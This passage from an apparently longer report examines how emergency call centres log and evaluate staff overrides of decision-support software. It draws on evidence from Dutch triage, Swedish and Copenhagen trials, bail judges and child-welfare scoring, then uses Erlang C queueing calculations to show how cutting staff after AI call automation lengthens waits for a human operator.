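Dispatchers can learn from replaying old calls only if the service can find the ones where they and the software disagreed. This requires an override log, which records each recommendation and what staff did in response. Control rooms usually store call recordings and dispatch times already, so software can fill in much of the log automatically. The reason for an override and the patient's outcome are harder to record.

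### What a usable record holds

| Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The recommendation as it appeared on the screen, with its score | Nobody can reconstruct it if the software had a fault |
| The software version and alert threshold | Reviewers blame the current version for an old one's mistakes |
| When the recommendation appeared, and whether staff could see it | An alert that came after the decision looks like one that staff ignored |
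| What the person did, and when | A late response looks like a prompt one |
| The reason for an override | A clinical judgment looks the same as a shortage of ambulances |
| The patient's outcome | Nobody can tell a good override from a bad one |

The log has to keep what staff saw, because a later recalculation may give a different result. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault had distorted some of the risk scores shown to staff. They could later work out what each score should have been but could not reproduce the fault, so their study depended on the county having kept the scores it displayed.

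The software version matters when judging overrides because developers update their software. Spangler and colleagues retrained the Swedish model twice during their trial, in December 2021 and June 2024, so their figure for how often staff followed the score covers three versions.

It can also be hard to determine what the person did. In Copenhagen, the system stored the time of every cardiac arrest alert, including the hidden ones, and whether the dispatcher heeded it. It could not store the moment when a dispatcher realised that the patient was in cardiac arrest, so Blomberg and colleagues asked trained evaluators to identify it by listening to the recordings.

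### Ignored alerts and silent agreement

When a dispatcher doesn't act on an alert, the log usually looks the same whether she read it and disagreed or never noticed it. Agreement is just as ambiguous, because a nurse who accepts the software's urgency rating may have checked it carefully or not at all.

Some overrides also look like agreement. Dutch out-of-hours medical services use a program called the Netherlands Triage Standard. A triage nurse picks one of 56 main complaints and enters the caller's answers, and the program produces an urgency from U0 (resuscitation) to U5 (advice only). The nurse can change the urgency, often after asking a supervising doctor. She is supposed to enter a reason, but the program lets her finish without one.

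In *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020), researchers listened to recordings of such calls from 2014 to 2016. In about 20% of them, the nurse had clearly overruled the triage program but had not entered the new urgency, so anyone relying on the program's records would have counted these calls as agreement. For example, a nurse might tell the caller that she was sending an ambulance immediately while the system still showed U3 (help within three hours). Three experienced doctors had to decide what the real urgency had been.

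A service can identify some unrecorded overrides by looking at what staff did next. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* does this for an emergency department whose software warned doctors about risky prescriptions. It counts an override when a doctor ordered both drugs despite a warning that they interacted. A doctor and a nurse then checked samples of 20 alerts of each type by hand. A dispatch service could similarly compare the recommended priority with the response it sent, but it would still not know the reason for an override.

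### Asking for a reason

A service can insist on a reason by blocking the screen until the dispatcher gives one. The delay itself matters little. If giving a reason takes five seconds, doing so for all 2,581 alerts in the Copenhagen group where dispatchers could see them would take about three and a half hours of staff time over sixteen months. If survival falls by one percentage point a minute, a five-second delay lowers a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

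The greater danger is that the box appears while the dispatcher is trying to hear whether someone is breathing, and she has an incentive to close it as fast as possible. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes three, some hurried dispatchers will agree, and in Copenhagen agreeing meant sending an ambulance and a doctor.

A fixed list of reasons is quick to use and makes answers easy to count, but those answers may reveal little. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a warning to doctors about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 cases (59.6%). In 650 of the 742, they chose the reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, but the alert did not check whether they did so. The list had no option for saying that the recommendation was wrong. Doctors raised that objection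 in the 98 free-text comments, where they also complained of disrupted work or wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that the decision belonged to a colleague.

Free-text reasons give a reviewer more information, but they take longer to write and somebody has to read them. Asking the dispatcher for her reasons after the call doesn't delay the patient's care, but the next call may come straight away, and if she has since heard that the patient died, she may remember her reasons differently.

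A sensible compromise would be for the system to log everything it can automatically, let the dispatcher mark a disagreement with one key, and ask her for a one-sentence explanation when the call ends. The log should show when she wrote it. The service could also ask dispatchers about a random sample of the cases where they agreed with the system, to get some idea of how often they thought about the recommendation first.

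### Override rates

Hospital doctors override most drug warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors in one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, and lists earlier studies with rates from 58% to 96%. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding a habit, so doctors miss alerts that could prevent harm.

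Override rates are not always high. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, a study from Saudi Arabia, emergency room doctors overrode 21.9% of medication alerts. The alerts may have been better, or the doctors may have been less critical of them, and the rate can't show which.

Override rates for a single alert can also differ between departments. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52% of these warnings, and emergency doctors overrode 4% (3 of 75). Across all specialties, doctors overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a drug before and, judging from the counts, about 4% when the patient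 had not. Family doctors probably renew more existing prescriptions, so the gap may have more to do with their patients than with how carefully they treat the warnings.

Two studies of the Dutch triage program show that an override rate reveals little about quality. Erkelens and colleagues studied stroke calls. Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, studied calls made during the pandemic by adults who were short of breath. Both teams obtained the final diagnosis from the patient's own doctor.

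| | Suspected stroke | Shortness of breath |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,269 | 1,833 |
| Staff overruled the program | 42.6% | 30.2% |
| Urgency raised / lowered | 364 / 177 | 228 / 325 |
| Sensitivity, program alone | 72% | 56% |
| Sensitivity after overrides | 86% | 54% |
| Specificity, program alone | 48% | 61% |
| Specificity after overrides | 40% | 65% |

Overruling did much more good on the stroke calls than on the shortness-of-breath calls, though a manager who saw only the rates would probably worry more about the stroke calls. On those calls, it gave about 97 more patients with a stroke or another emergency a high enough urgency, but rated about 46 more of the other patients too high. For shortness of breath, it removed the high urgency from about 63 patients who didn't need it, but also left five fewer patients with life-threatening conditions at high urgency.

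Erkelens and colleagues think that overruling made triage of the stroke calls safer but no less efficient, because the confidence intervals for specificity overlap. Overlap is a weak test for two ratings of the same calls. The eight-point drop in specificity is probably real, but the gain in safety still looks worth it.

Staff may overrule the program for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* notes that nurses overrule the program on instinct but also because the care centre is busy. If a nurse lowers the urgency because no doctor is free for three hours, the override reflects staffing, but a log that doesn't record reasons would count it as a clinical disagreement.

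### The option not taken

The Dutch teams could judge overrides because the urgency a nurse chose did not affect whether the patient had a stroke. Judging whether a decision helped the patient is much harder, because the service knows only what happened after the option staff chose. If a nurse overrides a recommendation to give advice and instead sends an ambulance, and the patient recovers, nobody knows whether he would have recovered at home.

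In the selective labels problem, earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a severe case in care after cardiac arrest. If doctors stop treatment because they expect no recovery, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. A model tested only on the remaining patients may look more or less accurate than it is.

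Adjusting for differences between patients doesn't solve the problem if staff acted on something missing from the records, such as the fear in a caller's voice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then give only a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, a researcher has to assume that, among cases with identical records, the decision was unrelated to the outcome. A good override violates this assumption because it uses information that the software lacks.

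### Hidden recommendations

A service can avoid much of the problem by randomly hiding some recommendations, as the Copenhagen and Swedish trials did. *Triage Score* (2026) explains how researchers can then compare decisions made by people alone, by people who see the recommendation, and by the software alone. Random assignment makes the first two directly comparable. Estimating how the software alone would perform still requires assuming that the records contain everything relevant, because the software never made the decisions alone.

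Hiding recommendations also shows how much of the staff's agreement with them is due to their influence. Swedish staff chose the patient the score favoured in 80.9% of comparisons when they could see the score and in 54.0% when they couldn't, so the score changed the choice in about 27 of every 100 comparisons.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Where nobody has run an experiment, the way an organisation assigns cases to staff can serve as a substitute. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used this approach in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* to study bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, and software gave them a risk score and a recommendation. By law they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

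Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases and departed from the software's recommendation in 18% of them. They released 54% of the defendants the software would have detained, and detained 12% of those it would have released. Outcomes are missing for the detained defendants because they had no opportunity to miss a court date or commit a new offence outside jail.

Judges worked in shifts, so chance largely determined which judge got which case, and each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show fairly directly how often such defendants commit misconduct. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, and extended the line to where a judge would release everyone below that score. From this they estimated how the software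 would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

At equal release rates, 90% of the judges did worse than the software. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average, an increase of 15%, and nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the software. Without random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse.

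The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so no one could have told them apart from an override log that left out outcomes. They differed in how they used information that the software lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

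The method assumes that judges pursue the goal the law sets. A judge who worries mainly about violence and cares little about missed court dates might look unskilled when she just has different priorities. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with several definitions of misconduct, including violent offences alone, and got similar results.

An ambulance service could try the same approach, since calls often go to whichever operator is free and some dispatchers send help more readily than others. It would work best for common complaints, because rarer ones produce too few calls to learn much about any one dispatcher. Copenhagen's software processed calls about only 1,110 cardiac arrests in sixteen months.

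### Staff who caught faulty scores

Accidental faults also let researchers test whether people notice a machine's mistakes. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has helped them by calculating a risk score from 1 to 20 from government records on the family. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the report is labeled "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

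The fault made database queries wrongly return zeros for some items, so some scores were too low and others too high, though most were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that should not have had it. Staff did better with scores that were too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations into underrated reports led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range.

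This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors, but staff were much weaker at spotting scores that were too high. They closed 43% of the wrongly labelled reports, compared with 34% of all labelled ones. The measure of a correct decision also relied partly on the recalculated score, which is itself a prediction. Outcomes were available only for the reports that staff investigated, so the outcomes of the underrated reports they closed are unknown.

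De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still read the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the program was introduced. A dispatcher also has an independent source, because she hears the caller herself, but she has only seconds to use it. A new dispatcher who has always worked with the software may also find it harder to work without it.

Software outages allow a similar test. Copenhagen's software was down for a quarter of calls, and Blomberg and colleagues found that the outages were spread evenly across times of day, dispatchers, and calls with and without a cardiac arrest. A service that has never run a trial could compare its results during outages with those at other times, as long as the software doesn't fail mainly when the control room is busiest.

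### What the Swedish overrides cost

The Swedish trial has fewer missing outcomes than most, because staff were deciding which patients crews should reach first, and crews eventually reached nearly all of them. After adding hospital records, Spangler and colleagues were missing data on each vital sign for fewer than 5% of patients, so their figures can be used to estimate roughly whether the overrides helped.

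Staff who saw the score chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 comparisons. They would have been right in an estimated 72.2% if they had always followed it, a difference of 3.9 percentage points, or about 26 comparisons. They overrode the score in only 19.1% of comparisons (about 126), so the whole loss comes from those cases, where their choices were right about 20 percentage points less often than the score's recommendations (3.9 ÷ 0.191).

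Many of the overrides were still right. Suppose that every comparison involved two patients (the average was 2.2) and that about 11% were ties, which would explain why random choices were correct 55.7% of the time. About 112 of the 126 overrides would then have had one right answer. Staff would have corrected the score in about 43 of these and replaced a good recommendation with a worse one in about 69.

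Hiding the score from some staff allows a stricter test of whether staff knew when to override it. Those who could not see the score disagreed with it in 46.0% of comparisons and were right 62.5% of the time. If always following the score would have been right 72.2% of the time in that group too, each disagreement lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average ((72.2 − 62.5) ÷ 0.460). Staff who could see the score gave up more than half of these disagreements, and the ones they kept lowered accuracy by about 20 points each. If they had been good at choosing when to override the score, the disagreements they kept should have lowered accuracy much less. Most of the bail judges did not choose well either, as their overrides were no better than random.

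The full-compliance analysis was unplanned. The counts are also small, and by a rough calculation an override could plausibly lower accuracy by anywhere from 4 to 37 points. Ties count as correct whichever patient goes first, which makes the difference look smaller. Without ties, it would be about 23 points.

Judging overrides by NEWS 2 may also have been unfair to staff. The model tended to favour patients with breathing trouble, fever or infection, whose vital signs often give them a high NEWS 2 score. A nurse who put someone in severe pain first may have had a good reason that NEWS 2 doesn't measure. The published results show which kinds of call the model favoured but give no reasons for individual overrides. Even a one-sentence reason for each of the 126 overrides would have helped to show whether they were justified.

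Letting the score decide when the model was confident, and leaving the rest to staff, would have been right in 71.8% of comparisons, almost the same as always following the score. This analysis was also unplanned, but it suggests that staff could keep the decision in about half of the comparisons with very little loss of accuracy.

### Learning from the log without punishing staff

For managers, the easiest use of an override log is to find broken alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that reminded emergency staff to check a patient's home medicines but also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Training staff would not have fixed it. In dispatch, many overrides on one type of call might similarly point to a question that the software handles badly.

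Managers should also watch for slow changes in how often staff follow the score, which an average would not show. Spangler and colleagues estimated that the odds of staff following it fell by 2% a month, which would more than halve them over the trial's 46 months, though the trend was not statistically significant.

The log is poorly suited to ranking individuals. Swedish dispatchers made only about 126 overrides in nearly four years, so each can have made only a few, and a ranking would mostly reflect luck. Angelova and colleagues had roughly 600 cases per judge and still considered their estimates generally too imprecise to determine how well each judge performed.

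Regulators could ask services to publish how often staff raise and lower the software's priority, how many overrides have a recorded reason, and how the patients fared. That would supply some of the evidence that Green wants before an agency relies on human oversight. Regulators would also need to check that services keep logs long enough to add outcomes, since the AI Act requires them to be kept for only six months at minimum.

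Audits that start from bad outcomes can make overrides look worse than they are. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* examined same-day deaths in Denmark among emergency callers who had not received the highest priority, out of almost 200,000 calls. Of the 18 potentially preventable deaths, 13 involved a departure from the dispatch protocol. That share is high even though departures are common (Norwegian call-takers followed their own protocol in 75% of calls on average). But the audit could not count departures that saved someone, because it excluded calls where a dispatcher ignored the protocol and gave the caller the highest priority.

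Staff notice which decisions get them into trouble. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, an interview study, many dispatchers said they followed their protocol to the letter even when they judged that the patient did not need an ambulance. They did so partly because of their training and partly to protect themselves against complaints and supervisory cases. Several said this obviously increased over-triage.

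Software may strengthen that incentive. The economist Alex Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation. Lenient recommendations made judges 30 to 40% more likely to be lenient in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake. A dispatcher has the same protection when following the program but has to defend an override alone.

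If managers question only overrides, a dispatcher is safest accepting advice she believes is wrong. Reviewing agreements as often as overrides would remove some of this imbalance. A service can also promise to keep the log out of disciplinary cases, but a court may still ask for it. The log should therefore include false alarms as well as missed emergencies, so that a coroner can judge an ignored alert in light of how often the software was wrong.

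## Staffing the human line

An override or a transfer to a person works only if somebody is free to take it. If software takes over most of an agency's calls and the agency cuts staff in the same proportion to save money, the callers who still reach a person will wait much longer, even though each remaining call-taker is exactly as busy as before and works just as fast.

### Why a small team answers slowly

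Calls arrive at random and vary in length. On a line with two call-takers, two long calls at once can leave the next caller waiting. On a line with eight, the next caller waits only if all eight are busy, and one of them will probably finish soon. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which every worker has a separate queue. One worker can then sit idle while callers wait for another, which cannot happen if all the workers share a queue.

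The Erlang C formula, which bears the name of the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang, gives the chance that a caller has to wait. The version here follows D'Auria (2011), in *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula*:

C(n, a) = X / (S + X)

where X = aⁿ / (n! × (1 − ρ)) and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

Here n is the number of call-takers and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The load, a, is the number of calls per hour multiplied by their average length in hours. With 120 calls an hour of three minutes each, callers bring six hours of talk every hour, so a = 6. The last symbol, ρ, equals a/n and is the share of time that each call-taker is busy. The average wait follows from C:

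mean wait = C(n, a) × h / (n − a)

where h is the average length of a call. The second part, h / (n − a), is the average wait of the callers who have to wait at all. It depends on n − a, the spare capacity, because a queue can shrink only as fast as the spare staff work through it.

If an agency has eight call-takers and enough calls to keep six of them busy on average, its spare capacity is two people. About 36% of callers wait, and those who do wait 90 seconds on average, so the average wait across all callers is about 32 seconds. If software takes three quarters of the calls and the agency keeps two call-takers, each is still busy 75% of the time, but the spare capacity falls to half a person. About 64% of callers then wait, for an average of six minutes, and the average across all callers rises to about 231 seconds.

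| Calls per hour reaching people | Average call | Call-takers | Time busy | Callers who wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 min | 8 | 75% | 36% | 32 s |
| 30 | 3 min | 2 | 75% | 64% | 231 s |
| 30 | 3 min | 3 | 50% | 24% | 28 s |
| 30 | 4 min | 3 | 67% | 44% | 107 s |
| 30 | 4 min | 4 | 50% | 17% | 21 s |
| 30 | 5 min | 3 | 83% | 70% | 421 s |
| 30 | 5 min | 4 | 63% | 32% | 64 s |
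| 30 | 5 min | 5 | 50% | 13% | 16 s |

With two people on the human line, the average wait across all 120 callers rises from 32 seconds to 58, even if the software answers its 90 callers instantly and never makes a mistake. A third call-taker cuts the wait for a person to about 28 seconds, slightly better than on the original line. A quarter of the calls therefore needs three eighths of the staff.

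Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain a rule of thumb for this, n = a + β√a, where n is the number of call-takers, a is the load and β sets the quality of service. Spare capacity grows with the square root of the load, so if the load falls to a quarter, spare capacity can fall only to a half. The two spare people in the original team become one, and the rule gives 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 call-takers, or three in practice. Strictly, the rule keeps the chance of waiting steady only in very large systems, but they show that it is also a good approximation in fairly small ones.

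Large commercial call centres can keep their staff much busier than a small human line can. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum's review of the field describes centres with hundreds of agents who are busy 90 to 95% of the time while about half of callers get an immediate answer. On a two-person line with three-minute calls and staff who are busy 90% of the time, callers would wait nearly 13 minutes on average. A manager who applies a large centre's utilisation target to a small human line will therefore leave callers waiting too long.

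Small increases in call volume can also lengthen waits sharply on a small line. Call Center Mathematics' *Properties of the Erlang formula* (2010) gives the example of an eight-agent centre where 10% more calls push the average wait from about 17 seconds to over 30. In the two-person case above, 10% more calls would raise it from 231 seconds to about 384. Callers also can't judge how much longer they will wait from the time they have already spent on hold, because under the formula's assumptions the expected remaining wait is the same after a minute as when they joined the queue.

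The formula assumes that calls arrive at a steady average rate and that nobody hangs up. Some callers would give up long before 421 seconds, which shortens the queue for everyone else, so the longest waits in the table are overestimates. But in an emergency many who hang up will call again, which the formula also leaves out.

### The calls that are left

Software takes the easy calls first. Police1's trade article *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers* assigns software the noise complaints, parking problems, repeat reports and requests for updates. It leaves people with violent incidents, medical emergencies, suicidal callers and anything else that needs empathy or judgment. The article is promotional and gives no source for its headline results, such as software fully handling 74% of non-emergency calls. But its division of labour is plausible, and it implies that the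 average call handled by a person gets longer.

It gives no call lengths, so the five minutes in the table is an assumption. If the calls that software takes average two minutes and twenty seconds, the remaining quarter must average five minutes for the overall average to be three. Thirty such calls an hour add up to two and a half hours of talk. Two people cannot keep up, and the queue would grow until callers gave up. Three people could keep up, but the mean wait would be about seven minutes. Matching the original 32 seconds takes five people, which is five eighths of the original staff for a quarter of the calls.

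Longer calls would lengthen waits even if the total load stayed the same. Call Center Mathematics compares a switchboard whose calls last 32 seconds with a help desk whose calls last about five minutes. Each has ten agents and enough calls to keep eight of them busy on average, but the average wait is 6.5 seconds at the switchboard and about 60 seconds at the help desk, because agents there take longer to become free.

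An agency can use the same effect to its advantage by having the software collect details before it hands a caller over. If that shortened five-minute calls to four minutes, the mean wait with the same four call-takers would fall from 64 seconds to 21. The saving disappears if the call-taker asks for the details again, as Copenhagen's dispatchers do with the address.

Harder calls may also tire people more. Routine calls, such as complaints about a barking dog, give call-takers a rest between emergencies like cardiac arrests, and those who handle only the worst calls lose that rest. In San Diego County, however, Captain Rowley told Police1 that the shift "just seems like a lighter day", partly because fewer people reach a dispatcher already angry after 20 minutes on hold for the wrong agency. This is a commander's impression from the first months of a system he chose, but the explanation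 makes sense, and having fewer angry callers could offset some of the strain.

### Answering standards and empty chairs

Under the main American standard, set by the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), centres "shall" answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and "should" answer 95% within 20. They are to check their performance every month. Morgan 911, a local 911 district, reproduces the text on its page *Learn more about NENA Standards*. The standard is voluntary unless a state adopts it. UCA, which oversees Utah's 911 system, has made both figures compulsory there.

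Under the Erlang model, the share of callers who wait longer than t is C(n, a) × e^(−(n − a)t/h). In the example, the original eight call-takers would answer only about 70% of calls within 15 seconds, and the agency would need ten to meet the standard. After automation, it would need four people for three-minute calls, each busy 38% of the time, or six for five-minute calls, each busy 42% of the time. Because they would spend more than half their time between calls, the room may look overstaffed.

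NENA measures answer time from the call's arrival to the point when two-way communication can begin. A voice program that picks up at once arguably meets that definition, even if the caller then waits two minutes for a person. The European Commission measures the time until a human operator answers. A centre that moved its front line to software could therefore do better on NENA's measure and the same on the European one, if callers waited as long as before for a person.

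The Commission's report, *Effectiveness of the implementation of the single European emergency number '112'* (2024), gives measurements but sets no common target. In 2023, 22 member states had an average answering time of ten seconds or less. These averages don't show the share of calls that ended before an operator answered, which ranged from 1% in Romania to 46% in Cyprus. Some of those callers had dialled by mistake or lost their signal, so the share isn't a direct measure of understaffing.

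England's ambulance services took a mean of six seconds to answer calls in July 2026, according to NHS England's *AQI Statistical Note* (2026). Their average response to a Category 2 call, the group that includes suspected strokes, was almost 30 minutes. Except in cardiac arrest, a few extra seconds on hold matter much less for these services than the wait for a vehicle. London's police have more trouble answering quickly. They answered 77.5% of 999 calls within ten seconds between April and September 2025, down from 85% in the same months of 2024, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Met Police urged to do more to answer 999 calls*.

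Some American centres are far below the standard. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026) includes an October 2025 police fact sheet that uses an Erlang calculator to estimate staffing needs. At an average of 332 emergency calls an hour, the department would need 100 operators on 911 over each 24 hours to meet the standard. On the six days listed, the department had between 24 and 34, plus some help from colleagues on the non-emergency line.

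| Day | Operators assigned to 911 | Calls | Answered within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2024 | 24 | 8,316 | 45.3% |
| 4 August 2025 | 34 | 8,152 | 64.5% |
| 14 August 2024 | 27 | 8,112 | 46.8% |
| 14 August 2025 | 28 | 8,591 | 43.8% |

Ten more operators helped a great deal on the first pair of days. On the second pair, one extra operator was not enough to offset a 6% rise in calls. This pattern matches what the formula predicts for a team near its limit, though a few days picked by the department are weak evidence.

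Money alone would not fix this quickly. Los Angeles had 92 vacancies, and fully training an operator takes about a year. The department hired 144 trainees in 2024 and expected 94 of them to be qualified by the end of 2025, so the other 50 had presumably left. It also lost 75 staff of all ranks between January and late August 2025, about 12% of its workforce.

Hiring has not eliminated waits at Atlanta's 911 centre. After taking on 48 people in one year and nine more in the next, the centre had only six vacancies, and it answered 82.73% of calls within 15 seconds and 84.88% within 20, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards* (2025). The small gap between the two figures is worrying because it means that only about one in eight of the callers still waiting after 15 seconds got an answer in the next five. If waits follow the Erlang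 pattern, those callers had about 38 seconds more to wait on average, and probably longer at busy times, because the figures mix busy hours with quiet ones.

### What San Diego and New Orleans have reported

According to Figueroa, callers whom San Diego County's voice agent, Hyper, passed on to dispatchers on one Tuesday in March 2026 spent an average of 128 seconds on hold, 39% less than the 211 seconds for non-emergency callers on the same day a year earlier.

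The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two days, and Figueroa does not report how many calls came in or how many dispatchers were on shift on either day. The 2025 average also covers everyone who rang the line, while the 2026 average covers only those who still needed a dispatcher. It is unclear whether the 128 seconds include the time callers spent talking to Hyper first.

Still, a drop of that size is plausible. The sheriff's office took more than 300,000 emergency calls and nearly 400,000 non-emergency calls in 2025. Hyper diverted almost 20% of the non-emergency calls in its first week. At that rate, it would divert about 80,000 calls a year, or 11% of all calls dispatchers answered. In a busy team, 10% more calls can nearly double the wait, so 11% fewer could nearly halve it. The diverted calls were probably shorter than average, which would make the effect smaller.

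Rowley later told Police1 that waits on the non-emergency line had been "cut in half". This and the 39% figure could both be right if the later average counts diverted callers as having waited no time. If a fifth of callers waited zero seconds and the rest waited 128, the average would be 102 seconds, just under half of 211. The 39% figure is the relevant one for a caller who wants a person. Rowley also said that dispatchers were answering 911 calls faster, but gave no figures.

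New Orleans reports how many calls its AI agent handles but not how long callers wait. The agent takes 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash, which the agency says frees about an hour of each dispatcher's day, according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. The other two to five callers, including those with new information or injuries to report, reach a person. The agency's spokesman said that it had audited every call during the trial and that "100 percent were processed properly", but the agency did not define "properly".

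Calls about one crash arrive in a burst, so diverting most of them from operators helps more than diverting the same number spread over a day. An operator who would have answered the sixteenth report of a collision can instead take a call about a stroke that would have had to wait. This is probably the strongest case for automation in an emergency control room, and the agency could demonstrate the benefit by publishing how quickly it answered other 911 calls during those bursts before and after it introduced the automated agent.

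None of these accounts includes the number of failed transfers, the number of callers who hung up while waiting for a person, or the longest wait after a caller asked for one. Each agency could produce all three from its phone records. The longest wait matters most, since a few callers could hold for ten minutes even when the average is 128 seconds. Until an agency or an outside evaluator publishes these figures, the claim that callers can always reach a person describes only how the systems are designed to work.

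### Who pays for idle staff

Spare capacity is expensive because the line must be staffed around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so filling one position takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Adding the third call-taker in the example, which cuts the wait from 231 seconds to 28, therefore requires more than four salaries. San Diego pays $150,000 a year for the Hyper software, after about $50,000 to set it up. Spread over 4.2 people, $150,000 is under $36,000 each, surely less than a dispatcher there earns. An agency that compares the two costs will usually buy the software first and may then find it hard to justify the extra position.

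The sheriff's office also spent six months on testing, which took up a substantial part of one full-time employee's work. It pays for Hyper from its technology budget, so the system doesn't draw directly on money for dispatchers' pay. But the office has no obligation to devote the time Hyper saves to the human line. If a later budget cuts dispatcher posts because there are fewer calls, callers who need a person could wait longer than they did before Hyper.

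For now, the office is adding people at lower cost. It plans a ten-person unit that will answer non-emergency calls from home, with less pay and shorter training than 911 dispatchers get. The office has 115 posts, 17 of them vacant, and ten of the vacancies are for this unit. If the unit works around the clock, only about two of its ten people will be on duty at a time. It would then be a small line like the one in the example, unless 911 dispatchers take its overflow calls.

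Los Angeles considered a similar split and rejected it. Its non-emergency operators take any waiting 911 call before they turn to their own queue, and the police told the city council that having operators answer only non-emergency calls would slow down 911. This is consistent with the formula, since splitting a team loses the advantage of a shared queue. But sharing the team makes non-emergency callers wait longer, because they are last in line whenever the room is busy. If asking for a person puts a caller in that queue, she faces the same wait.

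Agencies can also get more from their staff by having software answer only when every call-taker is busy, as Seoul does and as New Orleans says it does for crashes. With the original eight call-takers and 120 calls an hour, about 88% of callers would reach a person immediately, and the software would immediately answer the other 12%. A caller who reached the software and asked for a person would wait about 22 seconds for the next call-taker to finish, if few others had asked. This design doesn't reduce spending on salaries, which is probably why agencies under budget pressure prefer to have software answer first.

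Spare capacity matters most in a surge, when three people with software can cope better than eight people without it. Suppose calls in the example double to 240 an hour for an evening. Eight people without software can handle 160, so the backlog grows by 80 callers an hour. If the software still takes three quarters of the calls, it leaves 60 an hour for people. Three call-takers can handle exactly that many, so the queue would lengthen only slowly.

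A surge often changes the mix of calls. After a storm or an attack, more callers have real emergencies, and fewer calls fit the patterns the software can handle. If the software passed on half the calls instead of a quarter, three people would face 120 an hour and fall behind by 60 calls every hour. An agency that had kept all eight people, including the five that automation makes redundant on an ordinary day, would be back at its original load, with a mean wait of 32 seconds.

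English ambulance services, where people answer the phones, handled a surge in calls well during the heatwave of June 2026. They took about 30,000 calls a day and answered in seven seconds on average, according to the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data* (2026). Four years earlier, with about the same demand, the average was 36 seconds longer. More call-takers are the most likely explanation, although shorter calls would have had a similar effect.

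Missouri shows the effects of understaffing a call centre. Applicants for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, had to complete an interview, usually by ringing the state's call centre. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) models the queue using records from the lawsuit *Holmes v. Knodell*. The state had 200 to 300 staff divided between several tasks, but had estimated that it needed more than 400 on calls alone to answer 80% of them within two minutes. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and about half of all refusals were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. The judge ruled that this violated applicants' right to due process. Daw and colleagues know of no earlier ruling that an agency violated that right through the way it ran its operations, rather than through a rule or a decision.

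Applicants had no other route, so those who gave up called again, and the backlog generated more calls. Daw and colleagues show that the usual planning formula leaves such a line understaffed because it assumes that callers who hang up never call back. Since the state was struggling to hire and keep people, they recommend combining a smaller increase in staff with changes that make calls shorter or less frequent. Emergency callers have even less choice about calling back, and each repeated call may take an operator longer than the first, since the operator has to work out whether it is about the same incident.

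Federal rules required the interview within 30 days but set no limit on how long an applicant might spend on hold. The laws on automated decisions have the same gap. If a rule gives people a right to a human alternative but sets no maximum time to reach one, an agency can comply even if it has only two people answering calls.

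## Working by hand when the system fails

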